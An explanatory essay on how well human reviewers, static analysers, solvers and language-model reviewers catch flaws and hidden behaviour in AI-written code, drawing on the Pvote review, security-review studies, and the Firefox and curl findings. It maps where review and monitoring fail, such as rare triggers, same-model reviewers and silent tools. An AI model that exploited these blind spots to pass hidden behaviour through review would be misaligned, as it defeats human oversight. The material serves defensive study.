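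David Wagner, who ran the exercise with Yee, described the rules in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The reviewers received the design principles and an assurance document, a detailed argument that Pvote was secure and free of bugs. They could question the authors during the review. For part of the review they worked on a modified version, knowing that it contained at least one deliberate bug and that all deliberate bugs were within a marked 100-line region.

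Yee and Wagner had inserted three bugs, which they graded easy, medium and hard. Wagner later posted a modified version as a public puzzle and explained that they had chosen a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the count. This bug was a hidden behaviour as this report uses the term.

The reviewers spent about 20 hours on the program. Several found the easy bug, one found the medium bug, and nobody found the hard one.

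Three bugs and a handful of reviewers are far too few to estimate a detection rate. But the result does show that capable people can miss a bug in 100 lines even when they know that it is there, roughly where it is, and that the author may be lying about it. A normal reviewer has none of that information and much less time.

Close reading is tiring, so reviewers read less effectively at the end of a long session than at the start. This is a reason to read the code behind the most dangerous effects first, and another reason to prefer short programs.

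Trust was another problem, because it is hard to stay suspicious of someone who is being helpful. Yee and Wagner therefore told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might not always tell the truth. To save time, they promised honest answers to any factual question that the reviewers could in principle have checked mechanically or with an independent source, such as how a feature of Python works. A similar rule is useful with an AI author. It is better to ask a coding assistant where the program sets `folder` than whether the program is safe, because a reader can check the first answer in seconds but can check the second only by doing the review.

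The review also showed the value of specific questions. A reader asked "Can a voter cast two ballots?" knows which lines matter and when the work is done, unlike a reader told to "look for problems."

At the same level of effort, reviewing 100,000 lines would take an estimated ten person-years, or about 20,000 working hours. That is twelve minutes a line, so the expense program, with 32 non-blank lines, would take more than six hours. Few employers would pay for that much review of an office script, and reviewers working at this pace still did not find the hard bug.

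### Experiments on security review

Experiments with more people and simpler faults give a better idea of how often reviewers miss things. In 2021 Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. The change was about 140 lines long and left some user input unchecked. Each participant saw one of two versions, chosen at random. In one, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database query, a textbook mistake. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of vacation days and so receive money instead of paying it.

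Participants found the textbook mistake much more easily. After the first reading, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Sixty of the 146 participants, or 41%, still did not find it.

The negative number is the more worrying case for a reviewer of AI-generated code. Finding it takes no security training. The reviewer only has to ask what happens if the number is below zero, as part of accounting for every branch. But nothing in the code resembles a known attack, so a reviewer who looks for familiar patterns will miss it.

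In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions help. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups and gave them code with two known weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of encryption. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The other two groups got the same security instruction plus a checklist, either a general one or a short one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code.

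Participants who were asked to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find them. If the figure is a ratio of probabilities, at most one in eight people found a given vulnerability without the instruction, because no probability can exceed 100%. If it is a ratio of odds, as such figures often are, the starting rate could have been higher. In both cases the one-sentence instruction had a very large effect, and this is the best evidence for deciding what questions to ask before reading the code.

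The checklists, including the tailored one, brought no significant further improvement. That should lower our expectations of any written procedure, including the five steps above. I still expect the steps to do somewhat better than a checklist, because a reader can tick "inputs validated" without thinking but can't fill in the table of effects without going through the code. But no experiment described here tested that.

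Reviewers may also overstate how much attention they pay to security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers and asked what they focus on during review. Nine mentioned security, but once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

An older study had similar results. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, studied people who reviewed web applications by hand for security flaws. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues describes the reviewers' effectiveness as relatively low, and the 2022 paper cites the conclusion that manual review may be impractical because it can take several reviewers to find one vulnerability.

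Review still has some value. The same 2021 paper cites a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs. It also cites a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. Review can reduce vulnerabilities across thousands of projects, but the fact that a particular program passed review may still be weak evidence that it has none.

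### When nobody had to understand the code

The participants in these experiments read code written by people. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains how AI authorship changes the task. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI help has to understand it first, because otherwise the change probably won't work. This requirement is an unplanned safeguard, and it disappears when an AI system produces a change that passes the tests. The change can then reach the main program without anyone having understood it.

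The reviewer then has to judge both the code and how well they understand it, and people are bad at the second. Spinellis cites the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism much better than they do. Psychologists demonstrated it by asking students to explain devices such as can openers and sewing machines. He also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and overlook what it left out.

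Finally, he argues that a language model's faulty code tends to look like correct code, because the model generates likely continuations. Human mistakes, by contrast, have many causes, including slips, overload and misunderstanding, and another person who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting them.

The argument about the gate seems the strongest of these because it depends on how the work is organised rather than on psychology. It still has limits. Programmers copied code they did not understand long before AI, and Yee's understanding of every line of Pvote did not help his reviewers find the hard bug. The points about psychology and fluency are plausible, but Spinellis is applying general findings to code review and reports no test in which people reviewed AI-written and human-written code with the same faults. Consistent, conventional code might even be easier to read. But Improta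 and colleagues found that AI-written functions branch less than human-written ones, and a missing branch is hard to notice because there is no line to look at. The expense program's missing check for its own old report is an example.

Having reviewers write down what the code does in each branch restores some of the check that review is meant to provide. A reviewer who has to write one sentence on what happens when a column is missing will quickly find out whether they know.

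Some survey evidence suggests that reviewers are aware they don't fully understand AI-generated code. In the 2026 LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked about their understanding before the code merges, 58% said that they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Yet 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in showing that human reviewers are struggling. The answers are also self-reports, which can depend heavily on the question, as the Braz and Bacchelli survey shows.

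Understanding a program's intent is enough for many review purposes, but not for question 4, because the expense program's intent is clear and its errors are in the details.

### How much reading takes place

Recent studies of AI-written code mostly count reviews and comments in project records. Because they do not plant faults and count how many reviewers find, they can show whether someone reviewed the code but not which faults that person would have caught.

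Estimates of how often anyone reviews AI-generated code vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though it points out that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Among these pull requests, those from contributors with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the reverse for human-only work.

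*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less dramatic results. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell more, to roughly half their early-2024 level, for both human-written and AI-assisted code.

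These studies use different projects, periods and definitions of AI authorship, which helps explain the gap between 61% and a difference of 8 points. The findings also differ on whether review is increasing or declining. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed agent-written changes became much rarer by early 2026, but they cite other work in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both can be true if more changes get a reviewer and each reviewer does less.

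The amount of review activity is also a poor guide to quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more fixing.

### One company under load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to reviewers when AI output grows. It studies a single mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer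 was opening 44 a month, up from 21.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
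| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of changes that reviewers approved without comment doubled. The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment spent an hour reading it carefully or only glanced at it.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes that drew a written human comment rose by about two thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total number of changes grew much faster than the time reviewers had.

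The median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines. If all 44 of a developer's monthly changes were that size, reading them at the Pvote review's pace of twelve minutes a line would take about 540 hours, or more than three people working full time to review one developer. No company will review all its code that slowly, but it could do so for a few hundred lines that handle payments or passwords, provided somebody decides in advance which lines those are. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

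The strongest evidence against alarm is that the company's code did not visibly get worse. A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the period than before. In the weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If thinner human review had been letting through many more serious, obvious defects, both measures would probably have risen. He and colleagues read them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

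They are cautious about drawing stronger conclusions. The company may have applied the AI label more often to safer changes. The number of reverts also rose even though their share did not, with reverts per developer growing to 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Neither measure captures incidents or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

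People only revert what they notice, so the revert rate can miss hidden behaviour. The flat rate is good evidence about faults that show up within weeks of ordinary use, but a program that misbehaves once a year, or that quietly adds last month's totals to this month's, could sit in the code for a long time without affecting the rate. Many companies would miss even the faults that do surface, since only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach production.

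## What automated reviewers find and miss

Software now does much of the reviewing that people no longer have time for, using very different methods. A pattern scanner checks a program's text against a list of suspicious patterns. Abstract interpretation computes ranges that contain every value a variable could take. Symbolic execution turns a path through the program into a formula and uses a solver to look for an input that satisfies it. A language model reads the code and writes review comments. Anyone relying on one of these tools needs to know what a warning proves and what follows if there is none.

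### Pattern scanners

A pattern scanner first parses the program, turning its text into a tree of nested parts such as function calls and their arguments. It then searches the tree for the shapes that its rules describe, and reports the line of each match. Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used scanners, work mostly in this way. Suppose the employer, with question 2 in mind, writes a rule that flags any call to `open` that allows writing. In the expense program it matches one line:

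```python
with (folder / REPORT_NAME).open("w", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
```

The match proves that the line is there, but the warning is a false alarm. Another rule might flag any import of a networking module and find none, which proves that the listing contains no such import. That doesn't answer question 1, because the report still crosses the network if the clerk chooses a folder on a shared drive.

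Some scanners also trace data through a program. CodeQL, a tool from GitHub, can follow a value from a *source*, such as a file that outsiders can modify, to a *sink*, an operation where an untrusted value could do damage. With a suitable rule, it could connect `row["employee"]` to `out.writerow` and so find that a claimant can put a spreadsheet formula into the report. But someone has to think of the source and the sink beforehand, and probably no one has written a rule about programs that read their own reports.

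### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves, and for numbers the simplest useful description is an interval. Suppose a later version of the expense program rejects any amount below 0 or above 500, and then adds up one employee's claims:

```python
total = Decimal(0)
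for amount in amounts:      # each amount is between 0 and 500
    total = total + amount
```

The analyser needs an interval for `total` that is correct however many times the loop runs. It analyses the loop body repeatedly, each time merging the new interval with the old one.

| Pass | `total` before adding | `total` after adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 500] |
| 2 | [0, 500] | [0, 1,000] |
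| 3 | [0, 1,000] | [0, 1,500] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |

Each pass would raise the upper end by another 500, so after a few passes the analyser replaces it with infinity, a step known as *widening*. It then checks that the interval has stopped changing, which it has, because adding an amount between 0 and 500 to a number that is at least 0 gives another number that is at least 0. The interval therefore covers every possible run, and the analyser has proved that no total is ever negative, even for folders with more claims than anyone could test.

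Now suppose the program withholds a tenth of each claim as tax:

```python
withheld = amount / 10
paid = amount - withheld
```

If `amount` lies in [0, 500], `withheld` lies in [0, 50]. To subtract one interval from the other, the analyser pairs the smallest amount with the largest deduction and the largest amount with the smallest deduction. This gives [−50, 500], so it warns that the payment could be negative. `paid` is actually always nine tenths of the amount, so it lies between 0 and 450, but the intervals don't record that `amount` and `withheld` come from the same claim. More detailed descriptions can record this, but they take more computing time.

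A warning from a sound analyser proves only that the analyser could not rule out the behaviour it describes. If the analyser gives no warning, the behaviour never occurs, provided the analyser handles every feature the program uses.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution looks for a witness by running the program with symbols in place of the unknown inputs. At each branch, the tool records the condition under which a run would take that branch. A *constraint solver*, such as Microsoft's Z3, then searches for values that meet all the conditions at once. Finding such values is the satisfiability problem again, extended to numbers and text.

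The expense program reads a file in the claims folder as claims if the file's name ends in `.csv`, and writes its report to that file if the name is `report.csv`. To find out whether the program can read its own report, the tool uses the solver to look for a name that meets both conditions. The solver returns `report.csv`. A person can then put a file with that name in the folder and see that the totals are wrong.

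Suppose the assistant repairs the program by making it skip any file named `report.csv`. This adds a third condition to the formula, that *s* differs from `report.csv`. No value meets all three conditions, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. That result is a proof about the formula, and it applies to the program only if the formula also describes the program's environment correctly. On many office computers it doesn't, because Windows normally treats `Report.csv` and `report.csv` as the same file. If the clerk has renamed the report with a capital R, the repaired program doesn't skip it, so it counts the old totals as claims and then overwrites the file.

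The expense program's loops cause another difficulty because they can run any number of times, and each extra pass creates a new path with its own conditions. Branches multiply paths too, so twenty independent `if` statements in a row produce more than a million paths. Tools usually stop after a set number of passes or a set time. When a tool stops early without finding anything, it has at most ruled out violations on the paths it explored.

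### Features that analysers leave out

Most practical analysers are unsound on purpose, even when the underlying method is sound. The usual reasons are *reflection*, in which a running program looks up its own parts by name, and *dynamic loading*, in which it loads code that may not be in the listing at all. Suppose the expense program comes to accept claims in several formats, and takes the name of the right reader from a settings file:

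```python
reader = importlib.import_module(settings["reader"])
for employee, amount in reader.read_claims(path):
    ...
```

The analyser can't determine from this text which module the program will load. To remain sound, it would have to assume that the module could do anything, including delete files, open network connections or loop forever. It would then raise a warning on all four of the employer's questions for every program with such a line, and few people would keep using it. Designers therefore often have the tool ignore the loaded code or consider only a few likely modules.

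In 2015 Benjamin Livshits and nine colleagues named this practice in *In Defense of Soundiness*. They called an analysis *soundy* if it treats most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out some well-identified features. Every realistic whole-program analysis they knew of made such omissions deliberately. They accepted that full soundness would often make a tool too slow or too imprecise to use, but objected that researchers often didn't explain what they had left out, and asked them to do so.

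When an analyser reports that something never happens, it could still happen through a feature the analyser ignores. The report can still be useful. If the analyser comes with a list of the ignored features, the reviewer can search the program for them. Without a list, the reviewer can't tell whether the analyser ruled out a behaviour or didn't check for it. The expense program as it stands neither loads modules by a computed name nor runs text as code. But Python's `csv` module relies partly on code written in C, which an analyser for Python can't follow. The analyser has to use a summary of the module instead, often a handwritten one, and that summary becomes part of the trusted base.

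### Six tools against a solver

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, measured how often common tools miss flaws for which a solver can produce an input. They had seven language models write 3,500 programs in response to 500 security-sensitive requests. Their analyser flagged 55.8% of the programs, and the Z3 solver supported 1,055 of the findings with a concrete input.

A typical finding is a C program that can request too little memory for the data it will store. The expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` requests room for n whole numbers, usually at four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, values wrap round to zero at 2^32, so the analyser uses Z3 to look for an n such that 4n, after wrapping, is smaller than n. One answer is n = 2^30 + 1. Multiplying it by four gives 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4, so the program receives room for one number and may then write more than a billion.

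Blain and Noiseux compared tools on an earlier set of 250 programs from five models. Z3 had produced inputs for 90 of these programs. Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and three analysers for C together flagged 2 of those 90. In both cases, Semgrep had matched a different risky function in the same code, so none of the six tools detected an overflow in a memory request.

The comparison favours the solver in several ways. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analyser, and they tested its rivals on flaws that their own analyser had selected, so the test can't reveal the flaws it misses. The solver can also choose any n, even if the rest of the program never uses a number above 100. On most current desktop and server computers, the multiplication in that expression uses 64 bits, so (2^30 + 1) × 4 does not wrap. Blain and Noiseux did try seven flaws in small test programs built for the purpose,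 and six caused a fault or a successful attack, but seven hand-picked cases can't validate all 1,055. The result for the scanners is more secure, because they did not check arithmetic of this kind, and a lack of warnings from them was therefore not evidence about it.

### Language-model reviewers

A language-model reviewer receives the diff, usually with some surrounding code and instructions, and writes comments. Many are agents that can also search the rest of the project, run its tests and write new ones. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. He lists several things that AI analysers can do and older ones did not: notice when code doesn't match a comment beside it, compare code with the published rules of a network protocol, spot misuse of third-party libraries, and examine code for platforms on which his team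 can't run its other analysers.

In the expense program, a model might connect the pattern `*.csv` in one function with the name `report.csv` in another, and comment that a second run will count the first report. The comment by itself proves nothing. But the model can also write a test:

```python
def test_second_run(tmp_path):
    claims = "employee,amount\nAna,20.00\nAna,15.50\n"
    (tmp_path / "march.csv").write_text(claims)
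    for _ in range(2):
        write_report(tmp_path, total_claims(tmp_path))
    assert "Ana,35.50" in (tmp_path / "report.csv").read_text()
```

The test creates two claims in an empty folder, totals them twice and checks for the correct result. It fails because the second report gives Ana 71.00. Anyone can read these few lines and run them, so the failure is convincing even if the model is unreliable.

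If a model makes no comment on a change, a reviewer can't conclude anything with certainty, because the model does not search exhaustively and may not have considered the relevant line. Text inside the change can also mislead the model.

Review comments that nobody checks are weak evidence that code is unsafe. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini write nine office scripts much like the clerk's, for jobs such as sending templated emails and sorting files. They then told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review each script for security and list at most five problems. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. Kahn and Hastings recorded these findings without modification and concluded that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Some of the findings are probably serious, but they also include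 "dead code", and since every script got the maximum number, the counts don't show which scripts are safer.

### Firefox and curl

The best evidence on current models comes from projects whose maintainers checked the findings. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Firefox's developers moved from unchecked comments to tests. In their early audits, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only analysed the text of the code, and the false alarm rate was too high for the method to be practical at scale. In the current system, an agent is instructed to find a bug in a given part of the code and build a test case that triggers it. The system can then discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce.

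This process, run with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Of these, 180 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One bug found in the wider effort was 20 years old, and others had gone undetected through years of *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

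These numbers are impressive, but a "high" rating does not mean that anyone had a working attack. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Most attacks on the browser would need to combine several such bugs. Mozilla also doesn't say how many reports its engineers rejected, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the 271 fixes.

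The curl project publishes its rejections too. Its maintainers ended their payments for bug reports in February 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, was calling AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. The maintainers' verdicts on four batches of findings from 2026 show what kind of accuracy this is:

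| Month | Source of the findings | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| June | A Trail of Bits engineer, presumably using OpenAI's models | 22 | 1 |
| August | AISLE, a security company | 29 | 6 within days |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 22 issues in June, mentioned in Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026, varied in severity, and the six confirmations in August are an early count. In May, the report on Mythos's findings listed all five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but Stenberg and his colleagues rejected four of them. Three of the four described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the other was an ordinary bug.

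The November batch has the fullest breakdown. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe bugs, and one that was completely wrong. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The gap is partly due to curl's maintainers having recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

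The scanner had sent test cases with its reports, but a test case proves only that a behaviour exists. Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour breaks a rule, and for curl that depends on who could trigger it and what they would gain. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes AI as great at finding bugs and "still weak at understanding security context". The employer would face the same problem with a report that the expense program accepts negative amounts, which is a flaw unless negative amounts are refunds.

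An automated reviewer's suggested patches also need checking. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. More often the suggested patches were incomplete, and Stenberg's team had to work out the fix from a long report. Nearly two weeks after the batch arrived, eleven of the bugs were still open.

### When the tools fall silent

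The curl project also provides an unusually clear test of whether code is free of vulnerabilities when automated reviewers find none. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's tool, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that between 24 and 27 August AISLE reported six flaws that curl's maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

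Fort works for AISLE and presents the result as a victory over its competitors. One episode can't establish which tool is better, especially as Mythos and Codex Security had already helped to remove easier bugs. But the maintainers' own release notes, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), confirm that they published ten vulnerabilities with that release. Two of the most advanced tools available had nothing left to report when the program still contained at least six vulnerabilities.

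By 9 October 2026 the maintainers had 24 more vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, according to Stenberg's newsletter of that date. One was rated high severity. Some may be in code written after August, so they are weaker evidence about what the two tools had missed. AISLE also sent the project 160 problems that it did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg described most of them as real bugs in his newsletter of 25 September 2026.

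An approval from a language model is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model catches that kind of flaw. Suppose 10% of programs are flawed, and a reviewer catches 79% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms. About 2.3% of the programs it approves will be flawed. If it catches only 5% of the flawed ones, 9.5% of the approved programs will be flawed, which is barely lower than the rate before review. The approval looks the same in both cases, and no one knows the catch rate for a hidden behaviour that nobody has thought of.

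A review tool's settings also affect what it misses. rustc-dev-guide's *Reviewing with LLMs*, the Rust compiler developers' advice to their reviewers, recommends configuring AI review tools to produce fewer false alarms and fewer trivial comments. This is sensible, because people stop reading a tool's comments when too many are false alarms. But a model that comments only when it is nearly certain will probably leave some real flaws unreported, so a lack of comments becomes weaker evidence that the code has no flaws.

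### When one model family writes and reviews

Many teams use the same model, or two closely related ones, to write code and then review it, so the reviewer may repeat the writer's mistake. If a model takes "total the claims" to cover every `.csv` file in the folder when it writes the expense program, it may interpret the request the same way when it reviews the program. Extra reviews then help less than they appear to. If two reviewers each miss 21% of flaws, together they would miss about 4.4% if their misses were independent, but 21% if they missed exactly the same flaws.

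The figures of 79% and 21% come from an experiment in which Blain and Noiseux had models review flawed programs that the models had written. The models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its programs, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18. This is good evidence that a model can find flaws in its own code, perhaps because the review request told it to look for security problems, which the original request did not mention. A similar instruction had a large effect on human reviewers.

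However, every program in the experiment was vulnerable, so a model that labeled everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. The flaws also belonged to well-known categories, so a model's success in finding them is weak evidence that it would detect its own misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four newer Claude models wrote programs for 26 Python tasks, a Claude reviewer examined them, and the model that wrote each program repaired it. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the problems before and after. Repairs based on the Claude review reduced the average number of findings by 42%, or by 57% when the repairing model also received the scanners' findings.

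The extra improvement suggests that the scanners caught problems the Claude reviewer had missed or described too vaguely. It is also partly a result of the study's design, because the same scanners measured the outcome, and a model given the flagged lines can rewrite them. The effect was clearest for Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts. Findings in its code fell by 9% after review alone and by 29% when the scanners were added. Surikov attributes the 9% drop to the clean drafts, but it would also be this small if the reviewer missed the same problems as the writer. Repairs introduced at least one new type of finding in 15% to 22% of cases, so the repaired code needs another review.

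The Rust project's rustc-dev-guide warns that language models sometimes prefer AI-generated text, particularly from the same model. It tells reviewers to treat AI review as advisory and never to rely on the model that produced a change as its only reviewer. That seems a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Neither Surikov nor Blain and Noiseux gave the same faulty programs to a reviewer from another model family, so we can't tell how many flaws were missed because the writer and reviewer share habits and how many are just hard to find. Kahn and Hastings used a reviewer from another company but did not check its findings.

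Using a different kind of tool is a safer way to get an independent check than using a different brand of model. rustc-dev-guide advises reviewers, wherever possible, to have the model write or configure a rule for a pattern scanner and then run the scanner, instead of having the model search the code itself. For the expense program, the rule might flag every call that opens a file for writing. The clerk's employer can have someone read the rule once and test it on a few examples. The scanner then applies it the same way to every later version, and when it reports no match, the employer knows exactly which pattern is absent.

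## Limiting what a program can compute

The employer can use a scanner rule to check that one construct is absent from a program, or go further and decide which language the assistant may write in. Rice's theorem applies to general-purpose languages such as Python. In weaker languages, a tool can answer some of the same questions correctly for every program, because nobody can write the hard cases in them.

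In 2006, Tim Berners-Lee and Noah Mendelsohn gave similar advice for the web. Their "rule of least power", published by the web standards body W3C, recommends the least powerful language that suits the purpose, mainly because this makes information easier to reuse. Other software can search a table of weather readings or combine it with other data, but it can do little with a program that draws the same table on a screen. The rule helps reviewers for the same reason, since a checker is also software that has to analyze the text.

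| What the assistant may write | What a tool can always determine | What nobody can write in it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data | Anything about the data itself | Any calculation |
| Finite automata | Whether two patterns accept the same texts | A sum, or a count with no fixed limit |
| Loop-free expressions on fixed-size numbers | Whether any input breaks a given rule | A total over a list of any length |
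| Programs with bounded loops | The output on any one input | An open-ended search |
| General programs | What happens within a set number of steps | Nothing that a computer can do |

### Plain data and finite automata

With plain data, the assistant writes no program at all. It fills in a settings file for a program that people have already reviewed:

```json
{"claims": "*.csv", "report": "totals.txt"}
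```

A reviewer can see at once that `totals.txt` does not end in `.csv`, so with these settings the program will not read its own report. The program that reads the settings does all the computing and is part of the trusted base. Yee's voting software used the same design, with each ballot in its own data file.

The pattern `*.csv` is slightly more than data, because it sorts file names into those that match and those that don't. A *finite automaton* is enough to do this. It reads text one character at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states.

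Suppose the assistant edits the pattern for valid employee numbers, and the employer wants to know whether the new pattern accepts anything the old one rejected. A tool can run the two patterns' automata side by side and track the pair of states they are in. If one has 10 states and the other 12, there are at most 120 pairs. The tool visits every pair that some text can reach and looks for one where the new automaton accepts and the old one rejects. If it finds such a pair, the characters that led there form a text that only the new pattern accepts. If it finds none, no such text exists, even though the number of possible texts is unlimited.

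However, a finite automaton can't add up claims, or even check that brackets nested to arbitrary depth match, because both tasks need memory that grows with the input.

### Programs without loops

The next step up allows arithmetic and `if` statements but no loops. Such a program can't total a list, so the employer would split the work. A fixed program, reviewed once, goes through the claims and adds them up. The assistant writes only the rule for how much of one claim to count. Suppose that claims now identify employees by an eight-digit number, that amounts are in whole cents, and that the assistant returns this:

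```python
def counted(employee, cents):
    if cents > 50000:
        return 50000
    if employee == 30417785:
        return cents + 2500
    return cents
```

The third and fourth lines of the body might be left over from a correction someone made by hand. A reader would notice them in a function this short, but might not in a rule with two hundred conditions. Testing would probably miss them too, because a folder of 200 employees whose numbers are chosen at random from the 100 million possible has about two chances in a million of including this one.

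The employer asks whether any claim counts differently because of who made it. Since the function has no loops, a tool can turn it into one formula. The tool writes the formula twice, with employee *a* in one copy and employee *b* in the other, and uses a solver to look for values of *a*, *b* and `cents` that give different results. The solver might return *a* = 30417785, *b* = 10000001 and `cents` = 1. Anyone can run the function on these values and get 2,501 cents for one employee and 1 cent for the other. Comparing each of the two with a third employee shows which one gets special treatment.

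If the assistant deletes the two lines, the solver reports that no such values exist. This proves that the rule treats all employees alike for every amount, and nobody had to specify the correct total first. But the proof does not cover the fixed program, which people still have to review. The fault that doubles Ana's expenses would be there, because it lies in the choice of files.

Forbidding loops is not enough if numbers can be of any size, as they can in Python:

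```python
def cubes_make_42(x, y, z):
    return x**3 + y**3 + z**3 == 42
```

Mathematicians searched for decades for whole numbers that make this function return `True`. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three, each 17 digits long and one of them negative. Yuri Matiyasevich had completed a proof in 1970 that no method can determine, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Matos (2006) concludes from this, in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, that asking whether a program with bounded loops ever outputs zero is no more general than asking the same about a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

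The language therefore also has to limit its arithmetic. It can fix the size of numbers, for example at 64 bits, which leaves a very large but finite number of cases. Or it can forbid multiplying one unknown by another. If a program only adds, compares and multiplies by constants, the questions remain decidable for whole numbers of any size.

### Programs that always finish

A language with bounded loops fixes the number of repetitions before each loop begins. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a minimal language of this kind in 1967. Its programs can set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add one, and repeat a block the number of times given by a variable's value when the loop starts. The language is total, so the answer to question 3 is yes for every program in it. It can also express nearly everything an office needs, including the expense program's loops over files and rows.

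Guaranteed termination does much less for the other questions. Here is Goldbach's conjecture again, this time as a program that obviously finishes:

```python
def exception(n):
    """Return 1 if 2n + 4 is not a sum of two primes."""
    even = 2 * n + 4
    for p in range(2, even - 1):
        if is_prime(p) and is_prime(even - p):
            return 0
    return 1
```

The loop runs at most 2*n* + 1 times, and testing whether a number is prime also needs only a bounded loop. The function returns 0 for every *n* that anyone has tried. Proving that it always returns 0 would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. So nobody knows whether the function is equivalent to one that just returns 0.

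Matos proves that both of these questions are undecidable, which one open problem alone doesn't show. The proof uses the earlier argument about always-halting programs and the forbidden word, but with a function that returns 1 if another program's run ends at exactly step *n* and 0 otherwise.

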